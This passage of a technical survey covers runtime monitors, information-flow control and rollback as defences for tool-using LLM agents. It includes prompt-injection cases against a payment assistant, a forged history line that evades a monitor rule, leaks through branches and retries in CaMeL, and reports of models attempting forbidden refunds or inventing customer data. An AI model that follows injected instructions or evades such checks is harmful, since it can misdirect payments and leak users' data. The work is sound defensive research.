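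The new rule still allows the assistant to pay the same invoice twice on one approval, or to change the supplier's account between the approval and the payment. A better rule requires an approval for the same invoice, account and amount, and no earlier payment of that invoice. The monitor then blocks the payment if the hidden instruction makes the assistant change the account after the manager's approval. If the account changes before the approval, the manager sees the attacker's account number on the approval screen, and the monitor allows the payment if the manager approves it.

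Rules can also limit how old an approval may be. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule that data may leave the company only if someone consented within the last 24 hours. A monitor called MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. The researchers wrote the test records themselves, so the test shows what the rule language can express, but not how often such violations happen.

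### Which rules blocking can enforce

Elkoussy and Perez call a rule κ enforceable if some record τ already breaks it, whatever calls τ′ come afterwards:

∃τ ∀τ′: τ followed by τ′ violates κ.

The safety property "no payment before approval" passes this test, but the liveness property "the assistant eventually completes the task", or F done, fails it. The assistant could still finish on its next call, so a monitor can judge this rule only when the session ends.

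The definition includes some rules that blocking can only partly enforce. "Pay only after approval, and pay eventually" counts as enforceable because an unapproved payment permanently violates it. A monitor can block that payment, but it can't make an assistant pay.

### Four systems for checking calls

AgentSpec, Agent-C, VeriGuard and AgentLTL all check an agent's actions against written rules, but they check at different times and guarantee different things.

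| System | When it checks | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Before a tool call runs | It rejects calls that its rules catch, with no theorem about whole sequences |
| Agent-C | As the model produces a call, and always before the call runs | Each call it lets through leaves a record that can still obey the rules |
| VeriGuard | Once before deployment, then before each action | The code that makes the decisions meets its specification |
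| AgentLTL | Before each call, or on the finished record | The same record always gets the same verdict, but blocking depends on the setting |

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as rejecting the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSpec's checking as best-effort. Kekatos and colleagues view it more favourably, noting that its rules have a formal meaning and that some can take history into account.

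Before the agent runs, VeriGuard works out safety requirements with the user and has a model write a policy program. It then tests the program and tries to prove that it meets the requirements, revising it until the proof succeeds. Because this slower work is done in advance, VeriGuard only has to run a quick check of each proposed action against the finished program while the agent runs. However, the proof doesn't protect against errors or gaps in the requirements.

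Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues built, checks the whole record of tool calls each time the model proposes a new one. Developers write rules with operators such as Before and After, which can refer to the arguments and results of calls. For example, a rule can allow the agent to open an order only if it has already looked up a customer by email successfully and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record, translates the record and rules into logic, and uses an automatic solver to check whether any continuation could still obey the rules. If the solver finds one, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message, which has no effect on the outside world.

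If a model's internal probabilities are available, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so for their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Both versions satisfy the same theorem, which states that if the record obeys the rules so far and Agent-C returns a call, the record still obeys them after that call is added.

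"Obeys" here means that a permitted continuation exists, though the model may never produce it. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, an open file is acceptable until the session ends, when Agent-C reports an error if the file is still open. The theorem also assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data between the check and the call, so simultaneous requests could still break a rule.

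Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, each with a written policy. The table gives their results for the 115 shop tasks. "Obeyed" is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy throughout, and "safe success" is the share in which it also completed the task correctly. DynaGuard is a language model that checks each call against the plain-English policy.

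| Agent | Checks | Obeyed | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

A system that refuses every call that breaks its rules should score 100% on those rules, so the safe success figures are more informative. Agent-C's were higher than the unrestricted agent's in every comparison, including on the airline tasks. But it didn't always beat AgentSpec, which reached 38.7% on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, compared with 35.8% for Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and someone with more experience of AgentSpec might have written better ones.

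The difference between stronger and weaker protection was clearer when the simulated customer was dishonest. One asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund against its instructions, but Agent-C compared the requested payment method with the one in the order record and blocked the call. In 17 hostile shop scenarios, unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29.4% of the time, and with Agent-C it never did. With Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time for ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds.

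AgentLTL checks similar rules and also gives each finished record a score between 0 and 1, the weighted share of rules the record satisfied. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures built from simple arithmetic tools, with required sequences of 2 to 50 calls. The models usually chose the right tools but often called them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right answer 94% of the time but satisfied only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence.

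Blocking a wrong call and warning the model raised the average score for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 0.60 to 0.87, while Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 0.87 to 0.83. This setting doesn't guarantee compliance, because AgentLTL treats an immediate, identical second attempt as deliberate and allows it. A stricter setting, which ended the session after repeated violations, gave the lowest score for three of the seven models because they lost the chance to correct themselves. That count comes from the published scores; the paper's text gives the number as four. Stopping midway can also leave outside systems in an inconsistent state, although this isn't a problem with the arithmetic tools used here.

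### A monitor on recorded attacks

τ-bench policies apply to one shop and one airline. Kekatos and colleagues wanted to know how far a few general rules could go. They tested this on recorded agent sessions from two collections of attacks. AgentDojo contains prompt injections against agents that handle banking, travel, messages and office work. STAC contains 483 sequences of calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful one.

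The researchers wrote five rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They then used MonPoly to check existing recordings against these rules, without running any agents. MonPoly raised an alarm in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks in AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o, and it flagged 71.8% of the sequences in STAC. Three other monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number on STAC, so a fault in MonPoly is unlikely to explain the result.

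But the monitor also raised an alarm in 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo sessions, or 29.3%. If one session in a hundred contained a successful attack and these rates held, only about one alarm in 42 would be genuine. The false alarm rate was highest in banking, at 79.2%, because harmless banking tasks routinely involve paying people.

The false alarms come mostly from missing data. AgentDojo gives the agent only one message from the user, at the start. Nobody can approve an action the agent proposes, so none of its 6,899 recorded sessions contains an approval. The rule "no payment before approval" then becomes "no payment", which a list of forbidden tools could enforce without temporal logic. STAC allows several user messages, but a permission came before the harmful step in only 3 of its 483 sequences. Neither collection records the time of each call.

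τ-bench is different. Kekatos and colleagues found that the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded sessions. They couldn't measure attack detection there because τ-bench has no labelled attacks. A collection that combined its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would give a much fairer test of ordering rules.

More specific rules did somewhat better on the existing data. One flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never been a party to an earlier transaction. Compared with the general rule on payments, it reduced false alarms in GPT-4o's banking sessions from 44% to 24% and detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless sessions, but false alarms also fell in a larger one across many models.

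An attacker can get around this rule by planting a line that looks like an entry in the account history. This hid 94% of the transfers the rule had flagged. When Kekatos and colleagues changed the rule to trust only answers to lookups the agent had made, the trick stopped working, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. This change would not be enough for the office assistant, because its hidden instruction changes the supplier database itself, so a genuine lookup would return the attacker's account. Kekatos and colleagues also suggest trusting only contacts from before the session, which would help here, but they could not test this because the recordings lacked the necessary information.

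Rules about order cannot detect a message that is harmful because of its wording. On a third collection, R-Judge, which contains many such cases, the general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and wrongly flagged 16.3% of safe ones.

### The verifier tax

Recordings can't show what an agent does after a monitor blocks it. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran live agents to find out. They used the same τ-bench tasks as Kamath and colleagues, 115 for the shop and 50 for the airline, and two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model worked in three arrangements:

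- In Tool-Calling, the model's calls run immediately.
- In Triad, the model first plans, then proposes a call, then reviews it against general standards of correctness.
- In Triad-Safety, the review also has the shop's or airline's specific safety rules.

The reviewer, or verifier, is the same language model with different instructions, so it can make mistakes that a formal monitor wouldn't. If it rejects a call, the model gets its criticism and proposes another call. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal runs anyway. That happened in 28 of the study's 2,970 sessions, so it had little effect on the results.

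A separate program then looked for three kinds of violation: acting before confirming the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without permission, and using made-up data. Sah and colleagues define the safe success rate over n sessions as

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rewardᵢ × (1 − Violationᵢ),

where Rewardᵢ is 1 if session i ends with the correct result and Violationᵢ is 1 if the program found any violation in it. One violation is enough to make a session unsafe. The table gives total success first and safe success second.

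| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Safe success was below 5% in eleven of the twelve settings, yet Sah and colleagues report that the verifier stopped up to 94.1% of non-compliant calls (for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks). Sessions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without one, which they call the "verifier tax". They conclude that verifiers are good at spotting violations but that agents can't find a permitted alternative after a rejection.

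Their data don't support the first half of that conclusion very well. They found made-up data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop sessions, which implies that at least 620 of the 690 sessions with a verifier contained some. If those violations were the 6% that got past it, the verifier would have stopped about 10,000 others. But the whole study recorded fewer than 2,600 rejections across both models and both sets of tasks. The 94% figure therefore probably covers a narrower group of violations than the final check, and the verifier missed most of the made-up data.

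In one such session, the customer didn't want to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted these details, and the agent finished the task. Sah and colleagues recommend that ordinary code reject any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result, since a language model reading the conversation is bad at noticing such identifiers. Tracking where an agent's data came from makes this check possible.

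### Weak agents or restrictive rules

Low safe success under a monitor could mean that the rules leave no permitted way to do the task and need rewriting. It could also mean that a permitted way exists but the agent fails to find it, which calls for using or training a better agent.

Restrictive rules explain little of the verifier tax result. GPT-OSS-20B had a safe success rate of zero even without a verifier, and adding one hardly changed how many tasks it completed. Its recovery rate after a rejection was low, but it did badly at these tasks with or without a rejection. With the policy-based verifier, it completed 20.9% of airline sessions in which the verifier had rejected something and 23.3% of all airline sessions. Allowing longer conversations barely helped.

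Kamath and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 80% of the shop tasks while Agent-C blocked every call that broke the rules, so at least that share of the tasks can be solved within their version of the policy. With Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each safely completed only about 43% of the airline tasks, and the reason is less clear. Kamath and colleagues don't report how many tasks the unrestricted agents completed by breaking the rules, so Agent-C may have reduced total completions even where safe completions rose.

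Model size doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Qwen3-8B is smaller than either of Sah and colleagues' models, yet Agent-C raised its safe success rate on the shop tasks from 11.3% to 42.1%. Differences in the simulated customer and in how the studies checked for violations may matter more. Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the customer, while Sah and colleagues used the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, which may have given agents confusing answers. The second study's violation checks may also have been stricter. Kamath and colleagues' work is therefore evidence from stronger models on the same tasks, but it isn't a replication of the verifier tax.

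*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) controls for the agent's ability more directly. Its 45 test tasks add hazards, such as files the agent might overwrite, to 40 desktop computer tasks that the agent could already complete, while keeping a safe way to finish. Without a guard, the agent completed 62.2% safely and 37.8% unsafely. When the best guard model checked each action, unsafe completions fell to 33.3% and safe ones stayed at 62.2%. The guard prevented two of the 17 unsafe completions, and the agent didn't find the safe route in either case, although it could do the basic tasks and the rules weren't too restrictive. With only 45 tasks, a difference of two could easily be chance.

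Training may help agents complete tasks within the rules. Elkoussy and Perez used AgentLTL's score and two other performance measures to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. On their full benchmark, the model's compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. It still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching.

In their systematic review of August 2026, Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for claims like these as weak. They used GRADE, a scale for how certain a body of evidence is, and gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating, Very Low. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings, so they expect further studies to produce very different figures. Of the 38 studies they reviewed, six had a low risk of bias, fourteen a moderate risk and twelve a high risk. The other six made no empirical claim to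 rate.

The verifier tax rests on one study, which the review puts in the moderate group. The review attributes the result to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes, but that can't explain the near-zero safe success of unblocked agents. Its most favourable figure for monitoring, a 65% reduction in unsafe actions, also comes from one study, of household agents. Another weakness is that one person did the review's original screening, although three authors later repeated the search and largely agreed with each other. The GRADE ratings apply to measured results, not to proofs such as Agent-C's theorem.

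## Tracking where an agent's data came from

An agent can follow every rule about the order of its calls and still pay an attacker. Suppose the company lets its assistant pay invoices under £5,000 without a manager's approval. The assistant reads the paper supplier's email, then pays £4,200 to the account number in it. The rules permit both calls in that order, and neither call shows that an attacker chose the account.

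Information-flow control can catch this. It labels each piece of data by source and secrecy, carries the labels through the program's computations with the data, and restricts what labelled data may influence or reach. Dorothy Denning described it mathematically for ordinary programs in 1976.

### Labels and how they combine

The simplest trust labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and the simplest secrecy labels are "public" and "secret". A value computed from several others takes their most restrictive label. If the assistant adds a figure from the company's accounts to one from a stranger's email, the total is untrusted. If it quotes the payroll in a message, the message is secret.

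Labels can also name people, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. To track confidentiality, a label lists everyone who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. To track trust, a label lists everyone who could have written the data, so the summary's label includes everyone on either document's list. If the same two groups could edit the two documents, any of the four people could have influenced the summary.

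Two rules then cover most tool calls. A call with serious consequences may run only if trusted data alone led to it, and a call may send data only to people allowed to read it. The second rule also prevents accidental leaks, where there is no attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment, then names the treatment in its email to a colleague. The rule would block the email because the colleague isn't among the appointment's permitted readers.

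### Noninterference

Data can influence an action without being copied into it. Suppose an agent's plan is to pay today if an email mentions a discount, and otherwise to wait. The payment contains no text from the email, but its date shows whether the email mentioned a discount. Researchers call this an implicit flow, and direct copying an explicit flow.

Noninterference rules out both. For trust, it compares two runs that start with the same trusted data and differ only in their untrusted data, and requires them to make the same protected choices. If x ≈ y means that two inputs agree on everything trusted, and P(x) ≈ P(y) means that the program's protected choices agree, the requirement is

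x ≈ y ⇒ P(x) ≈ P(y).

For the assistant, x could include an honest invoice and y the same invoice with a hidden instruction. If the payee is a protected choice, both runs must pay the same account. The secrecy version instead changes the secret data and requires everything the public can see to stay the same.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even on identical data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) therefore compare the probabilities of outcomes. Their definition lets protected data affect whether a program finishes, but they prove a limit on the resulting leak. For example, if the two runs fail to finish with probabilities of 2% and 4%, the statistical distance between their visible outcomes (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most 3%, the average of the two.

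Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive for agents, because in practice it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after an agent has read something secret. Their system guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which covers copied data but not implicit flows.

### How CaMeL keeps the email away from the plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection. It develops an idea from the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed dividing an agent's work between a model that can act and a model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design, which works in four steps:

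1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the emails.
2. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, it calls a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an amount or a date.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and records the sources and permitted readers of every value.
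4. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice.

| Step in the plan | Result | Untrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the paper supplier | The account number on file | None |
| Read the supplier's latest email | The invoice, with the hidden instruction | The email |
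| Ask the quarantined model for the amount | £4,200 | The email |
| Pay that amount to the account on file | A call for the policy to check | The email, for the amount only |

The plan has no step that changes the supplier's account number, and the planning model can't add one because it never receives the hidden instruction. The quarantined model might follow that instruction, but it can only return the wrong amount. If the policy requires a trusted account number and caps amounts taken from emails at £5,000, the company would at worst overpay its real supplier by £800.

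A stricter policy can make the assistant useless. One example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. That policy would block this honest payment and every other payment whose amount comes from an emailed invoice.

The labels also have to be stored with the data, or an attacker's account number saved last week would look trusted today. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, stored data keeps its label, so the number would still be marked untrusted when retrieved. An ordinary supplier database has no field for such a label, so the company would have to add one.

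### CaMeL's security and cost in later tests

Several groups have since run CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo, the collection of attacks and everyday tasks that Kekatos and colleagues used. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, and the user's task in only 195 of the 629 attacks. SecureClaw is a competing defence, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks.

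Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies enabled. The table combines their results for two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5.

| CaMeL on banking tasks | Completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Policies off | 66 of 96 runs | 5 of 622 runs |
| Policies on | 36 of 96 runs | 0 of 588 runs |

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks by itself, while the policies almost halved the number of completed tasks. The policies would probably matter more against an attacker who knew about CaMeL. AgentDojo's attacks were designed for ordinary agents, which can be tricked into taking new actions. An attacker targeting CaMeL would do better to corrupt the data in an action the plan already contains.

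CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which proposes a competing defence.

### Two other designs

In FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, the model chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, as in an ordinary agent, rather than writing the whole plan in advance. But FIDES replaces any untrusted value with a variable name before the model sees it. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its value, or have a quarantined model extract something from it.

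Sometimes the main model needs information from the data to choose the next step. FIDES can then restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options, and show that answer to the main model. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which is too little for a hidden instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it. But ten such answers together can distinguish 1,024 cases.

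Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column shows the percentage of tasks that can't be done unless data determines the next step.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Data must choose the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
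| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Averaged over the four groups, policies cut the ordinary agent's score from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered 8 of the lost points. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew to 16 points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes with the variables.

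Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES with policies. (AgentDojo's own scoring gave FIDES three failures, which they judged to be scoring errors.) But they labelled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, and a real company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose. The version they tested also left out the restriction to short answers, so these results don't show how well that restriction works.

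Garby and colleagues took a third approach with their agent, RANDORI. They wrote it in a small programming language of their own and proved in Lean that every program in that language satisfies their version of noninterference. CaMeL has no comparable theorem. RANDORI's planner first tests its program in a simulated world, where error messages can't contain an attacker's text, and the finished program then runs once on the real data.

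The program may also "endorse" a value, which means relabelling untrusted data as trusted. A user needs this to pay a friend using the payment details on the friend's website, for example. The planner must decide whether to endorse a value before seeing it, and Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing a value can't leak a secret. But if an attacker has changed the details on the website, the user will pay the attacker.

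With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The comparison with CaMeL favours RANDORI because RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can relax those through endorsement. Without endorsements, its score with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 36 to 30.

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

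CaMeL checks a tool call only when the plan reaches it, so an agent may do a lot of work, some of it irreversible, before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues added to CaMeL in September 2026, checks the plan before any tool runs.

Suppose the planning model writes a careless plan that takes the account number from the email. CaMeLoT turns it into a state machine:

Start → Read email → Extract account → Pay → Done

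It marks the account number as untrusted, because the quarantined model extracted it, and carries the mark forward to the payment. A model checker called nuXmv then tests the machine against policies in temporal logic, such as

AG(pay → payee trusted).

Here AG means "always, on every path through the plan". The Pay state breaks the rule, so nuXmv prints the path that leads to it. CaMeLoT rewrites this counterexample in plain English and sends it to the planning model, which might write a new plan that looks up the account in the supplier database instead. The new plan goes through the same check, and CaMeL's own policies still apply when the plan runs.

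To keep the machine finite, CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on branches and loops. It assumes that either side of a branch may run and that a loop may repeat any number of times. This catches violations on every path, but it also rejects some safe plans, such as one that makes a payment only after a condition has ruled out the dangerous case.

Because the whole plan is available, CaMeLoT can check liveness properties, which a monitor can't enforce by blocking calls. For example, a computer security team might require the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT can reject a plan with no step that does this, but it treats tools as black boxes, so it can't guarantee that the step will work.

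Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can currently read a file. The researchers then ran both systems on the 97 harmless tasks, with plan repair switched off.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed a plan that worked | 42 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| The plan succeeded only under CaMeLoT's checks | 9 |
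| The plan succeeded only under CaMeL's checks | 7 |
| The plan failed to do the task under both | 22 |

They emphasise that the systems agreed on 59 of the 75 tasks in the first four rows. But when the two run together, a plan has to pass both sets of checks, so the combination would complete 42 tasks, compared with 49 for CaMeL alone. Repair might recover some of these, but the experiments don't measure how often a counterexample leads to a working plan, or how many tokens early rejection saves.

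CaMeLoT also caught seven deliberately unsafe plans for the security team, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL's policies can't naturally express. A harder test was to derive rules from the user's request, so that CaMeLoT could also reject safe plans that do the wrong thing. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required changes for 85 of the 97 tasks. For the other 12, a wrong rule could block a good plan or let a bad one through.

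### Leaks through branches, retries and other agents

Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The first comes from code that doesn't run. Suppose a plan has two public variables, a and b, which both start as true, and these three steps:

1. If the bank balance is above £50,000, set a to false.
2. If a is true, set b to false.
3. If b is true, send an email to an outsider.

With a high balance, step 1 sets `a` to false and labels it secret. Step 2 then doesn't run, so `b` stays true and public, and the policy allows the email. With a low balance, `a` stays true, step 2 sets `b` to false, and no email goes out. The outsider learns whether the balance is above £50,000, although the interpreter treated `b` as public throughout. An attacker who controls only an email can't write such a plan, so this leak would normally occur only if the planning model happened to write one.

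The second leak is in CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and the loop allows further attempts. Twenty bits are enough to identify any whole-pound balance up to about £1 million.

Checking code before it runs can prevent leaks of the first kind. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a system that does this with the type checker of the Scala programming language. In TACIT, a function that handles secret data can't send messages, write files or change anything outside itself, whichever branch it takes. FIDES deliberately doesn't block implicit flows, and its guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

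Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL without policies, and asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetched the data from a second and put the summary into its instructions to a third. Those instructions included an attacker's text from the database. The third agent's planner treated all of it as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

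Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The demonstration is stronger evidence of the problem than these rates, because the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited that problem.

### False invoices and tired approvers

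Even perfect tracking can't show whether an invoice is genuine. If the paper supplier bills the company for goods it never ordered, a correct plan still sends the money to a correctly labelled account. Untrusted text can also mislead the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the model to return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person.

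Some requests also leave an important choice to the data. "Pay this week's invoices" doesn't name a supplier, so the emails determine who gets paid. The company could let an email select one supplier from its approved list. With 64 suppliers, that gives an attacker at most six bits of influence over each payment and no way to add an account. A request to carry out whatever instructions a file contains can't be restricted this way, and FIDES blocks most banking tasks of this kind.

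The problem grows when an agent operates a whole computer instead of a few business tools. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), one version of CaMeL for such agents wrote plans that averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and a model's output decided 24 of those branches. CaMeL's AgentDojo plans averaged 5 calls and 4 branches, 2 of them decided by a model. Untrusted data still can't add a step to the plan, but with so many branches, an attacker may be able to do harm by influencing which existing steps the agent takes.

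A company can have a person decide whenever a policy blocks a call. Doshi and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation cause habituation and "security fatigue". In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, CaMeL blocked roughly a quarter of the harmless tasks. At that rate, an assistant that handles 40 tasks a day would ask for approval about ten times a day, nearly always for legitimate work, and the person would soon start approving requests without checking them.

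Doshi and colleagues would ask a person only when an action might cause real harm, and would block or allow the rest automatically. That depends on accurate data labels, which take a lot of work to write by hand, so they propose that every tool supply labels with its data, and use a hazard analysis to decide which data flows matter. The same labels could also help people answer the remaining questions. For example, a manager asked to approve £4,200 to the paper supplier would probably stop if the request noted that the account number came from an email and differs from the one on file.

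## Undoing an agent's actions after a fault

Suppose the manager overlooks that note and approves the payment, and the paper supplier phones two days later to ask for its money. A patch to the assistant's source code might prevent the next theft, but someone would still have to recover the £4,200 and correct the account number in the supplier database.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing turns from the model's input doesn't undo a file write or a request to an outside service. Restoring only the database isn't enough if a hidden instruction to change an account number is still in the agent's saved notes, because the model may read it later and change the number again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability. In most of the systems it covers, someone who discovers a poisoned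 memory has no way to list the decisions it affected.

### Which actions can be undone

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, as with an edit to a file under version control. It is compensable if a second action can make up for most of the harm, as a refund does for a payment. It is irreversible if neither is possible, as when an agent discloses a secret. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration:

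- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever undoes the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The invoice assistant's actions range from easy to impossible to undo.

| Action | Kind | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's account number | Reversible, if the harness saved the old number and nobody has used the new one | Write the old number back |
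| Queue a payment for 5 p.m. | Reversible until 5 p.m. | Cancel it |
| Pay the real supplier twice | Compensable | Ask for a refund, which needs the supplier's agreement |
| Pay an attacker | Usually irreversible | Ask the bank to try to recover the money |
| Email the company's bank details to a stranger | Irreversible | Move to a new account |

The payment tool appears in three of these rows, so a tool's name isn't enough to tell whether its effects can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools on a five-level scale. They put 333 in the safest class and 115 of the other 203 in the least recoverable one. These ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less recoverable class.

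Restoring an old state can also destroy later work. If a clerk adds thirty suppliers on Tuesday, restoring Monday's copy of the database corrects the account number but deletes all thirty. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy erased edits made after the agent's. Merging the versions kept later edits to separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early system for undoing agents' actions, offers two methods. In reversal, a language model writes a command that should undo the original one. Other people can keep using a database in the meantime, but the model may get the command wrong. In versioning, GoEX holds a database transaction open until the user accepts the result, or keeps old versions of files in Git, a version-control program. Versioning doesn't depend on the model, but it uses more computing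 time and can make other database users wait.

GoEX tests model-written undo commands in an isolated container, but a model also writes the test. When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting access, so an agent asked to send a Slack message doesn't get the user's bank credentials. It chooses which credentials to supply crudely, by looking for the service's name in the request. Patil and colleagues describe the design but don't measure how often its undo works.

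### Holding effects back until a check passes

Databases have long used transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A harness can treat an agent's task in a similar way:

1. **Record.** The harness saves the supplier's record as it stands.
2. **Stage.** The assistant changes a private copy of the database, and its payment goes into an outbox instead of to the bank.
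3. **Check.** The harness examines the changes and the outbox together. It finds that the payment depends on an account number from an email.
4. **Commit or roll back.** If the check passes, the harness updates the real database and sends the payment. Here it fails, so the harness discards both, and no money has moved.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that works like this. Its rule for committing a transaction T is

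commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

T may commit only if it is valid under the current constraints C (the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy), its outside effects E are still pending, and its local writes W and deletions D can still be undone.

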